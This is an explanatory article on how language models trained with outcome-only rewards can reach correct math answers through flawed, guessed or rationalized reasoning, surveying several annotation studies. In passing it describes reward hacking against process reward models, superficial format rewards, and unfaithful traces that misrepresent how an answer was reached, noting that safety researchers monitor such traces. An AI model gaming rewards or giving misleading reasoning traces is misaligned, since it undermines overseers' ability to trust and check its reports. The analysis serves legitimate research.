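# Correct Answers from Flawed Reasoning in Language Models Trained on Outcome Rewards

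## What outcome rewards check and what they leave unchecked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many current models write out some working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to thousands of words and tends to include trial calculations, a change of plan and some checking before it reaches the answer.

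*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prominent published recipes for training reasoning models mainly reward the final answer. A model can therefore receive full reward for a solution that contains an invalid step or a lucky guess. This matters because people often read the trace as the reason for the answer. Engineers search traces for the source of a mistake, and safety researchers monitor them for signs of bad behaviour.

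### How the reward works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The reward is "verifiable" when a program can compute it by a fixed rule. For mathematics, developers collect problems with known answers. The model produces a rollout, one complete attempt with a trace and an answer, and puts the answer in an agreed place, such as a box. A short program extracts the answer and compares it with the known one.

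Write q for the question, t for the trace, a for the extracted answer and k for the key. The outcome reward is then:

R(q, t, a) = 1 if a = k, and 0 otherwise.

The trace t appears only on the left side of this formula, so replacing it with a better argument, or with nonsense, would not change the reward as long as the answer stayed the same.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a reward for correct answers that puts no constraint on the reasoning. They added a format reward for placing the reasoning trace between two tags, but this reward does not depend on what the trace contains. Format rewards can be superficial. In an example from Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), part of the format bonus depends on whether the output contains the word "Step" or "Therefore". Bista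 warns that a model can learn to produce perfect formatting around wrong reasoning.

Guo and colleagues trained the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, at the same question, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group average. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the four correct rollouts more likely, because their rewards are above the average, and the other twelve less likely. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

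Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a false or pointless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

A process reward instead scores the steps. In its simplest form it is a sum, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, with one score for each of the n steps in the trace. Human markers can supply the scores, but in large training runs they usually come from a process reward model, a second neural network trained to score steps. A solution with a correct answer can therefore still receive a lower reward if some of its steps are flawed.

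### One answer, two routes

In one competition-style problem, the task is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are all at least 0. The answer is 32.

A sound derivation takes a few lines. Since none of the three variables is negative, the first absolute value is just x + y + z. The second depends on which is larger, x + y or z:

- If x + y is at least z, the left side is (x + y + z) + (x + y − z) = 2(x + y), so the condition becomes x + y ≤ 4.
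- If z is larger, the left side is (x + y + z) + (z − x − y) = 2z, so the condition becomes z ≤ 4.

Together these mean that x + y and z are both at most 4. In the xy-plane, the points with x + y ≤ 4 and no negative coordinates form a right triangle with two sides of length 4 and an area of 8. The region extends straight up from this triangle to a height of 4, so its volume is 8 × 4 = 32.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) prints a trace in which a small language model also answered 32. The model wrote that the region is a "square" with corners at (0, 0, 8), (0, 0, −8), (0, 8, 0) and (0, −8, 0). Two of those corners have negative coordinates, which the problem rules out, and a flat square has no volume. The model then gave the area as 16² = 256, but 16 is the length of the square's diagonal, and the area is 128. It multiplied 256 by 1/8,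 which it described as the area of a "unit cell", to get 32.

Both routes earn a reward of 1. If the model had corrected only its area, it would have answered 16 and earned no reward. If most of the other attempts in its group failed, GRPO would make this whole text, including the unit cell, more likely.

### False positives and their kinds

A false positive is a solution whose final answer is correct but whose reasoning contains a substantive flaw. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts these solutions into types, and its examples show that some flaws matter much more than others.

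The mildest flaws are harmless slips, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for the absolute value of x. Missing justification is more of a problem. A model might divide both sides of an equation by x without checking that x is not zero, or test a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and claim that it holds for every n. The conclusion is true in these cases, and a marker could often supply the missing justification. No one could justify an invalid step, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The volume trace contains several invalid steps.

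A model can also reach a correct answer by guessing. In another problem that Chen and colleagues reproduce, Jason repays a debt by babysitting for 39 hours. His hourly pay rises from $1 to $6 over six hours, then starts again at $1. The correct total is $132, which is six full cycles at $21 each plus $6 for the last three hours. The model added up some of the early hours, with mistakes, and got $44. It then multiplied by 3, without giving a reason, and answered 132. This looks like a guess, but the trace alone can't confirm that. The model may also have had the total in some form before it wrote the last line. The multiplication would then be a post-hoc rationalization, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines as a case where the model first arrives at an answer and then generates a trace to explain it.

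A reader can find a slip, a gap or an invalid step in the text. Guessing and rationalization are harder to establish because they concern where the answer came from. A rationalization can be a flawless argument, in which case the solution is not a false positive.

Researchers also disagree about which flaws are substantive. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs an LLM judge (a language model that marks solutions) to treat reasoning as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, and its list of flaws includes arithmetic errors and skipped steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) grades proofs more leniently, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. The same solutions could look much worse under the first scheme than under the second, so a published rate of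 false positives partly reflects how strict the markers were.

### Soundness and faithfulness

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a trace is a good argument and whether it shows how the model got its answer. A trace is sound (the paper's term is "valid") if each step is correct and the steps together support the conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on to reach the answer.

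*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from the question to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the question shapes the reasoning trace, which then shapes the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful when the question also influences the answer directly, bypassing the trace. This can happen because a neural network does a lot of computation that never appears as text.

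The volume problem can illustrate all four combinations. The cases in this table are hypothetical:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The model works out the triangle and the height, multiplies them, and gets 32 from that calculation. | The model recalls 32 from its training data, then writes out the correct triangle argument. |
| **Unsound** | The model multiplies its false area of 256 by 1/8 and reports the result. | The model recalls 32, then makes up a square and a factor of 1/8 that lead there. |

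The outcome reward is 1 in every cell. The real trace clearly belongs in the bottom row, but researchers can't tell from its wording which column it belongs in. They have to intervene, for example by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes too.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

The false positive rate is the share of correct-answer solutions whose reasoning is flawed. It is easy to confuse with the share of flawed-reasoning solutions that reach a correct answer. Both fractions have the same numerator, but their denominators can be very different.

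Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems on an easy test and 1,000 on a hard one. These counts are invented, and they assume that every wrong answer comes with a flawed trace:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound trace | 810 | 180 |
| Correct answer, flawed trace | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong answer, flawed trace | 100 | 800 |
| Flawed among correct answers | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
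| Correct among flawed traces | 90 of 190 (47%) | 20 of 820 (2%) |

The false positive rate is 10% on both tests. This is the rate to use when deciding whether to trust the reasoning behind a correct answer. The other rate, how often flawed reasoning passes the answer check, drops from 47% to 2% simply because the hard test produces so many wrong answers.

Puduppully and colleagues report an extreme case of correct answers with invalid reasoning. They trained small models on worked examples, without rewards, using synthetic school-level problems for which a program can check every step. In one version, each problem came with a reasoning trace from a different problem. The resulting models never produced a valid trace, yet they answered 82% of problems correctly when the problems were no longer than those in training. Most of those correct answers were on short problems.

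In statistics, "false positive rate" usually means the share of bad cases that pass a test, which here would be the share of flawed traces with correct answers. Shao and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense when they discuss models that accept invalid proofs. Other papers may use a different denominator, which is worth checking before comparing their figures.

### Why developers reward answers anyway

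Outcome rewards leave the reasoning unchecked mainly because checking it would take too much work. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. This produced about 5.3 million solutions, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens. No team of mathematicians could mark them all line by line, but a program can compare each final number with an answer key using very little computation.

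Whether an answer is correct is also hard to dispute, though a good checker has to recognize different forms of the same answer. The simple checker in Bista's textbook compares strings of characters, so it would treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Reasoning is much harder to judge. When Mang and colleagues had four people annotate solutions, they had to discard four problems that were beyond the annotators' abilities or whose solutions the annotators could not confidently follow.

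Process reward models avoid the labour but make errors of their own. Agrawal and colleagues note that these models can be biased, poorly calibrated and vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model under training finds ways to score well without doing the task better. Guo and colleagues rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks on these grounds, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. They also left the reasoning alone because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model could discover.

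During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Like the reward, that score depends only on final answers, so it doesn't measure how many of the solutions were sound. Shao and colleagues point out that this kind of reward also doesn't work for some tasks, since a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare with a key.

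## How often experts find flawed steps behind correct answers in mathematics

The most direct way to measure how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning is to have people with mathematical training read the solutions, as five research teams did between 2022 and 2025. The false positive rates they found range from 3.5% on grade-school word problems to 100% for some models on olympiad problems. Much of the variation arises because the teams chose very different problems and some marked far more strictly than others.

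### Rates rise with the difficulty of the problem

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) at Google introduced Minerva, a general language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also made an early count of false positives, meaning correct answers reached through incorrect or incomplete reasoning. They checked the 62-billion-parameter version's answers to 100 questions from MATH, a set of about 12,000 school-level problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, with 20 questions from each level.

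The rate was below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. After weighting each level by how often the model answered correctly there, the team estimated a rate of 8% for MATH as a whole. The samples were small, with at most 20 solutions per level, so the 30% represents six solutions or fewer, and changing one verdict would move it by at least five percentage points.

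Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, had experts mark a much larger collection of 3,400 solutions, half of which had a correct final answer. The solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two sets of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an exam before they started. They looked for the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, with a reference solution to help. A step counted as wrong if it contained a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it left out a justification that the argument needed. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded any solution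 on which no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30% of the material.

Among solutions with correct answers, the annotators found a flawed step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH.

Discarding disputed solutions probably made these rates too low. On Omni-MATH, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the solutions eventually judged error-free, but on only 48% of those eventually judged to contain an error (a group that includes solutions with wrong answers). Flawed solutions were therefore probably more common among the discarded solutions than among those kept.

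Harder problems also need longer solutions, which leave more room for error, but the extra length explains only a little of the increase. GSM8K solutions had about 5 steps on average, and flawed Omni-MATH solutions had 8.6. If each step were as likely to contain an error as on GSM8K, the extra length would raise the false positive rate from 3.5% to about 6%.

A more important reason may be that sound solutions are scarcer on hard tests, so flawed ones make up a larger share of the correct answers. Suppose that on any test, 5 of every 100 attempts reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. On an easy test where another 90 attempts are sound, the false positive rate is 5 out of 95, or about 5%. On a hard test where only 5 attempts are sound, it is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

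### Reasoning models on olympiad problems

Two studies from 2025 marked solutions by models trained with RLVR. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathOlympiadEval, a dataset of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, to 204 competition problems, of which 146 ask for a final answer. This group is different from the developers of DeepSeek-R1. Mathematics graduate students with long experience of competitions marked the solutions with the official ones at hand, and different people reviewed each verdict in three rounds. They accepted a solution only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, without gaps.

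The models answered 117 of the 146 problems correctly, and the annotators accepted the reasoning behind 58 of those answers, so the false positive rate was 50.4%. It was 46.2% on problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and 100% on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), though the models answered only 13 IMO problems correctly. The remaining problems came from OpenMathReasoning, a collection that other developers use as training data. The paper's introduction describes 57.7% of the sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions as flawed, but its results give 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. Only the second reading fits the other figures, and it makes the false positive rate for this collection 42.3%.

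Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, found even higher rates on the IMO shortlist, the pool of about 30 problems a year from which the organizers choose the exam. They drew on 455 shortlist problems from 2009 to 2023 and tested DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and three OpenAI models. The seven evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or held or were studying for a relevant doctorate. To count as correct, a solution had to deal with every part of the problem and contain no significant error.

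On problems with a final answer, the models answered correctly between 31% and 63% of the time. The evaluators found a fully correct solution behind 14.3% of o3-mini's correct answers, 12.5% of o1's and none of the other three models'.

The paper gives no counts for these percentages, so they may be based on very few solutions. The figures for o1 would fit one sound solution among 8 correct answers, and those for o3-mini would fit two among 14. Some results also can't cover all 455 problems, because the paper reports that 3.8% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions were fully correct, and no whole number out of 455 rounds to 3.8%.

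Guessing can also produce correct answers to shortlist problems. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for every function f satisfying f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). The model tries some simple forms, observes that f(x) = kx works, and stops. That is the correct answer, but the main task is to prove that no other function works. A strict marker will fail nearly every solution of this kind, even though an answer check passes them all.

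This table gives the rates that the teams published as numbers, or that follow directly from their figures:

| Study | Models | Problems | Correct answers marked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewkowycz and colleagues | Minerva 62B, one answer per problem | MATH, all levels | At most 100 | 8% |
| | | MATH, level 5 | At most 20 | 30% |
| | Minerva 62B, one success in 256 attempts | MATH | 25 | About 30% |
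| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| | | MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| | | OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| | | Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |
| *Right Is Not Enough* | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | OpenMathReasoning | 52 | 42.3% |
| | | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 46.2% |
| | | IMO | 13 | 100% |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o3-mini | IMO shortlist | Not given | 85.7% |
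| | o1 | IMO shortlist | Not given | 87.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0, o1-mini | IMO shortlist | Not given | 100% |

### Repeated sampling and rare successes

The third row of the table covers problems that Minerva answered correctly only once in 256 attempts. When a model attempts a problem many times, the false positive rate depends on which attempts the researchers count. Pass@K, a common measure, is the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the correct final answer. Majority voting instead selects the most common answer among the samples, and Best-of-N selects the solution that a separate reward model scores highest.

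Pass@K is the easiest of these to inflate, because one lucky attempt is enough. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem but reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning in 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one such attempt in 256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so Pass@256 would usually count the problem as solved. A majority vote would rarely pick an answer that appears in only 1% of attempts.

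At least one of Minerva's 256 answers was correct on 84.5% of MATH problems (its Pass@256 score), but majority voting got only 43.4% right. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined the least trustworthy successes, 270 cases where the correct answer had lost the vote and appeared exactly once. They read 25 of these and estimated a false positive rate of roughly 30%, compared with 8% for single answers. After removing the estimated false positives, they put the true Pass@256 score at about 68%.

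Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied repeated sampling in more detail. They tested six Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models on problems from MATH, Omni-MATH and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with up to 256 samples per problem. Annotators read the selected solutions step by step. Accuracy generally rose with more samples, whether a program checked the answers or people checked the reasoning. But a gap between the two scores remained at every sample size, even when a process reward model guided the search one step at a time, so extra sampling did not eliminate the false positives.

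The team compared Pass@K with Best-of-N for the largest Qwen model on AIME problems. Pass@K was far ahead when only the final answers were checked, but its lead was much smaller once the annotators had removed the false positives. Researchers often treat Pass@K as a ceiling, the score a model could reach if its best attempt were always selected. Wang and colleagues conclude that the real ceiling is considerably lower than the automatic score. They published their rates only as charts, so the table omits them.

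GRPO gives a correct rollout more weight in training when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If exactly one of 16 rollouts is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, but if half are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. The Minerva sample suggests that lone successes are the correct answers most likely to have been reached through flawed reasoning.

### Model strength and strictness

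Stronger models do not always have lower false positive rates. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the twelve models they tested had a notably higher rate than the others, and that all had higher rates on harder problems. On AIME problems, however, Wang and colleagues found higher rates in the general-purpose Llama models than in the Qwen models built for mathematics. Even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the Llama model with 70 billion, which more often skipped essential steps or made logical errors.

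Comparing models across studies is harder. Minerva's 8% on MATH is lower than the 18.8% in ProcessBench, although the ProcessBench models were newer and mostly stronger. One likely reason is that Minerva 62B answered only 27.6% of MATH questions correctly, and those were probably the easier ones. The marking also differed. The Minerva team read its own model's answers, while ProcessBench had outside experts look for the first error.

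The false-positive rate among the 25 rare successes that Lewkowycz and colleagues sorted depends heavily on the marking standard. Four used a clearly wrong method, and two more were false positives on problems that required reading a diagram written as computer code. Four had the right reasoning with a minor mistake, four were correct but did not explain their steps, and the remaining eleven were fine. Counting only the first two groups as false positives gives a rate of 24%. Including the minor mistakes raises it to 40%, and also including the unexplained solutions raises it to 56%. The team's own estimate was roughly 30%.

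The other studies differ in what they count as an error. MathOlympiadEval rejects a solution for any logical gap, while Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, annotators ignore missing derivations but mark every false statement as an error, even if the model later corrects it. The f(x) = kx solution would probably pass under this rule because it asserts nothing false, but MathOlympiadEval would reject it for its unjustified conclusion.

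### Whether the marked flaws matter

If annotators reject solutions for harmless slips, or for leaving out steps that any mathematician could fill in, a high false positive rate is weak evidence of poor reasoning. The teams' published examples give this objection some support.

In one MathOlympiadEval problem, a station uses one of four passwords each week, chosen at random from the three it did not use the week before. Given that it uses password A in week 1, the task is to find the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly observed that the probability of A in each later week is (1 − P)/3, where P is the probability for the week before. Starting from 1, it worked through the weeks and got 61/243, which is correct. It then checked this with a general formula that had a sign error, made a second sign error while evaluating it, and got 61/243 again. The annotators recorded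 the solution as flawed because of these two errors, but both are in an unnecessary check, and the rest of the solution is sound.

Wang and colleagues give a similar example. A model was asked for the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It gave the sum as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way. They list this as a false positive, even though their own rule allowed annotators to overlook such slips.

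Missing arguments vary greatly in importance. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| when f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model found a quadratic that gives 17, the correct answer, but never showed that nothing larger is possible. A reader could fill this gap quickly using the three points the model had already chosen. Since a = 2f(0) − 4f(½) + 2f(1), |a| is at most 8. The same method limits |b| to 8 and |c| to 1.

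Another problem, from MathOlympiadEval, is to find all non-negative whole numbers m and n such that (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) = m². The model tried the values of n from 0 to 6, added some inconclusive checks on common factors, and declared that n = 0 is the only solution. That is correct, but the whole difficulty is ruling out every larger value of n, and the model's solution makes no real progress on that. Both solutions assume a general result after checking particular cases, but only the earlier one is close to a proof.

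Other solutions cannot be repaired. In a geometry problem from the same dataset, the model reduced the requested quantity to 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is a length greater than 5. It then stated that this expression equals 3, which is the correct answer. But the expression equals 3 only when x = 0, which the problem rules out.

A short solution isn't always an abbreviated version of a good one. Wang and colleagues reproduce an answer by Llama 3.1 70B to an AIME problem about overlapping sets. It has seven headed steps, including one for deriving a formula and another for simplifying it, but it never gives a formula. It still ends with the correct answer, 245. A reader can't restore the missing steps because the text doesn't indicate what they were.

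A lenient marker can also mistake a false step for a brief one. Lewkowycz and colleagues give this calculation as an example of a correct answer with unexplained steps:

sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The final answer is correct, but both factors are wrong. The model treated arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 as arcsin 0.9, which is not valid. The true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112, and their product is also 0.09. By the team's definitions, this looks more like a clear false positive than a correct solution that needs more explanation.

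Newer reasoning models write a long trace and then a shorter solution for the reader, so annotators may also be marking a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI hides its models' traces, so Mahdavi and colleagues could judge only the final solutions. The MathOlympiadEval solutions average about five steps, which suggests that its annotators also marked the shorter text. Mahdavi and colleagues looked at traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini and suspected that some unsupported claims arise because the model has difficulty selecting what to include in its response. Mang and colleagues similarly noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini tended to cut its reasoning short, even at a high effort setting. Some of these models may have had a better argument than the one they presented.

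Even so, small slips cannot explain most of the verdicts. Annotators attributed 59.8% of the flawed solutions in MathOlympiadEval to logical fallacies and 34.1% to guessing, which leaves about 6% for calculation errors and everything else. In the Minerva sample, 24% of the rare successes were false positives even when minor mistakes and unexplained steps did not count. The objection is still a good reason to distrust exact rates, particularly those from studies that reject every gap.

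### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since these studies, but human marking of newer ones does not yet give a comparable rate. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to difficult open-ended mathematics problems. Human annotators judged 58% of the 1,860 steps correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors. These figures include solutions that fail to solve the problem, so they don't show how many correct answers had flawed reasoning.

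The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of solutions that reach the correct answer through a shortcut. Under blind conditions, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including 101 in mathematics. The researchers deliberately oversampled suspected shortcuts, so the share of shortcuts in this sample would overstate how common they are.

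They instead used the experts' labels to correct an automated auditor. They estimated how often the auditor raised false alarms and how often it missed a real shortcut, then adjusted its counts for the full collection. The adjustment raised the estimated shortcut rate for every combination of model and subject. Shortcuts therefore remain a problem in strong recent models, and the auditor had undercounted them.

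### What marking cannot show about training

A false positive rate describes a model's solutions but does not show how training led to them. Google trained Minerva to predict the next token of mathematical text, without any outcome rewards. Minerva still produced false positives, so outcome rewards cannot be their only cause. The models in ProcessBench and in the study by Wang and colleagues also produced false positives. The ProcessBench models came out before DeepSeek-R1, and Wang and colleagues did not test any of the newer models that write long reasoning traces.

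The two studies of RLVR models found the highest rates, but they also used some of the hardest problems. Neither tested a version of the same model without outcome training. The overall rate in MathOlympiadEval, 50.4%, is close to the 51.8% that Zheng and colleagues found for older models on Omni-MATH. That similarity may be a coincidence, since the problems and marking rules differed.

Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that models often invented false facts to support their solutions. They conjecture that training on final answers causes this, but they can't test this with their data. Zheng and colleagues make the more limited claim that false positives reveal a weakness in rewarding answers alone, and their counts support it. Whether training on such rewards makes a model's later reasoning worse is a separate question.

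Even marking the same model before and after training could give a misleading result. Suppose a model first answers 100 easy problems correctly, with flawed reasoning in 5 of them. After training, it does equally well on those and also correctly answers 50 hard problems that it could not answer before, 20 of them with flawed reasoning. Its false positive rate has risen from 5% to 17%, although it does no worse on the easy problems and has gained 30 sound solutions. Researchers would have to compare the two versions on the same problems to separate the effect of training from the effect of difficulty.

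## Why flawed reasoning can still end in the right answer

An invalid argument gives no reason to expect a correct conclusion, so every false positive needs some other explanation. Mang and colleagues looked for these explanations in solutions by Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a small model they had trained with an outcome reward. The model wrote four solutions to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (a qualifying contest for AIME), OlympiadBench and MATH-500 (a 500-problem selection from MATH). Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had reached a correct answer, and four annotators checked and revised it as they read the solutions.

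Annotators classed 152 of the model's 403 correct answers (38%) as false positives. The published taxonomy covers 131 cases, and the paper does not explain the difference.

| Category | Cases | Example | Why the answer is still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | The model rewrites log(x²) as 2 log x without checking that x is positive. | Another term in the equation already forces x to be positive. |
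| Numerical coincidence | 22 | The model gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22. | The question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | The model finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it is always even. | n² + n = n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive numbers is even. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | The model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes x = 73 on the next line. | Nothing in the trace explains it. |
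| Unverified assumptions | 18 | The model assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral. | In this problem, it is. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | The model gets the imaginary part of a complex number wrong. | The question asks only for the real part. |

In 73 of the 131 cases, the model neglected a precondition, generalized from a few examples or made an unproved assumption, and what it assumed turned out to be true or harmless. Contest problems probably make this more common because they tend to have regular patterns and symmetrical extreme cases, so a model that assumes such a pattern or symmetry will often be right.

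Outcome irrelevance also covers errors that cancel, as when a model introduces an extra denominator and later forgets about it.

The form of a question can make numerical coincidence more likely. For example, a question may ask for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. If the correct sum is 29, fourteen fractions between 0 and 1 give that answer, so a model that finds the wrong fraction can still answer correctly.

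The structure of a problem can have the same effect. In one of the team's examples, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the moves in the correct order but counted each move as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still correct, because one round sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y) and a second sends it back to (x, y). Undoing any even number of rounds therefore gives (−7, −1), but the model's reasoning did not mention this.

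### Three flaws in one solution

Mang and colleagues print one solution that contains three of the six flaws. The task is to find all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every n:

f(n + 1) − g(n + 1) + 1 = g^(f(n))(n) + f^(g(n)+1)(n)

Here f^k(n) means f applied k times, so f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n. Both pairs fail at n = 1. It then wrote down f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, which the team counts as a miracle step. It checked this pair only at n = 1, where both sides equal 2, and gave it as a solution. This is inductive overgeneralization, because the equation has to hold for every n.

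The model still had to show that no other pair works. It assumed that g(n) = 1, correctly reduced the equation to f²(n) + 1 = f(n + 1), and substituted f(n) = n. But it read f²(n) as n squared, got n² + 1 = n + 1, and noted that this is not true for all n. It concluded from this that f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 is the only solution.

The team classifies the misreading as outcome irrelevance, since the final answer is still correct. But the error is worse than that label suggests, because the model substituted the pair it gave as its answer, and its calculation, taken at face value, rules that pair out.

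The miracle step may have been a guess. After two simple pairs had failed, f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 was a natural pair to try next. As in the babysitting problem, though, the trace alone can't confirm that the model guessed.

### Asking for the answer without the reasoning

Mang and colleagues tested whether the model had access to answers without reasoning by making it give a final answer immediately. They used beam search, which builds many candidate answers in parallel, token by token, and keeps the most probable ones. They looked for the correct answer among the top 64.

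The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was on the list for 83% of problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of false positive. The team infers that the model can often reach the answer without relying on its written reasoning. When a derivation fails, the model can still jump to the answer, and an outcome reward reinforces this behavior.

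This test is lenient because a list of 64 candidates can include answers that the model would rarely choose. For one AIME problem, the printed sample of candidates has ten other numbers before the correct answer, 540. The gap between 83% and 63% may also depend on very few problems. The paper gives no counts, but if the 83% comes from the 21 miracle-step solutions in the taxonomy, the gap is about four solutions.

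### Easy problems, guesses and partial calculation

Some of the problems may be easy enough for the model to solve without written working. Mang and colleagues doubt this, because the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in a single attempt even when it can reason. But false positives come only from problems the model answered correctly, which are probably easier than average.

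Models can also do a fair amount of calculation without writing it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports tests on 43 benchmarks in which models had to answer without a reasoning trace. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. Some of the questions test factual recall, but a correct answer without written reasoning does not by itself show that the model remembered it. A model with 4 billion parameters can presumably do much less than GPT-5.5, but many models have some of this ability. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), the median accuracy of 29 models on MATH-500 was 22.3% when they had to answer at once and 77.2% when they could reason first.

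Blind guessing explains little here, though it can work on a multiple-choice test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random picks would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. OlympiadBench answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, yet the team found the correct answer about as often there as on the other benchmarks. Some answers can still be easy to guess even when the range is unlimited. The OlympiadBench answers listed in the paper include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, which is among the first functions anyone would try.

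A model could also make an informed guess by combining the numbers in a question in plausible ways. The team's data give this idea some support. For an AIME problem with the answer 468, the paper prints thirteen of the candidates, and all but one are multiples of 13, including 312, 208 and 325. Simply recalling 468 would not produce that pattern, which looks more like partial calculation with a number from the problem.

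Errors that cancel out can explain some solutions in the taxonomy, but not the probe's results, because there the model writes no steps in which errors could cancel.

### Recall from pretraining

Mang and colleagues think memory probably contributes to these correct answers. Models learn from web pages, some of which contain test problems with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and there is good evidence of it in related models.

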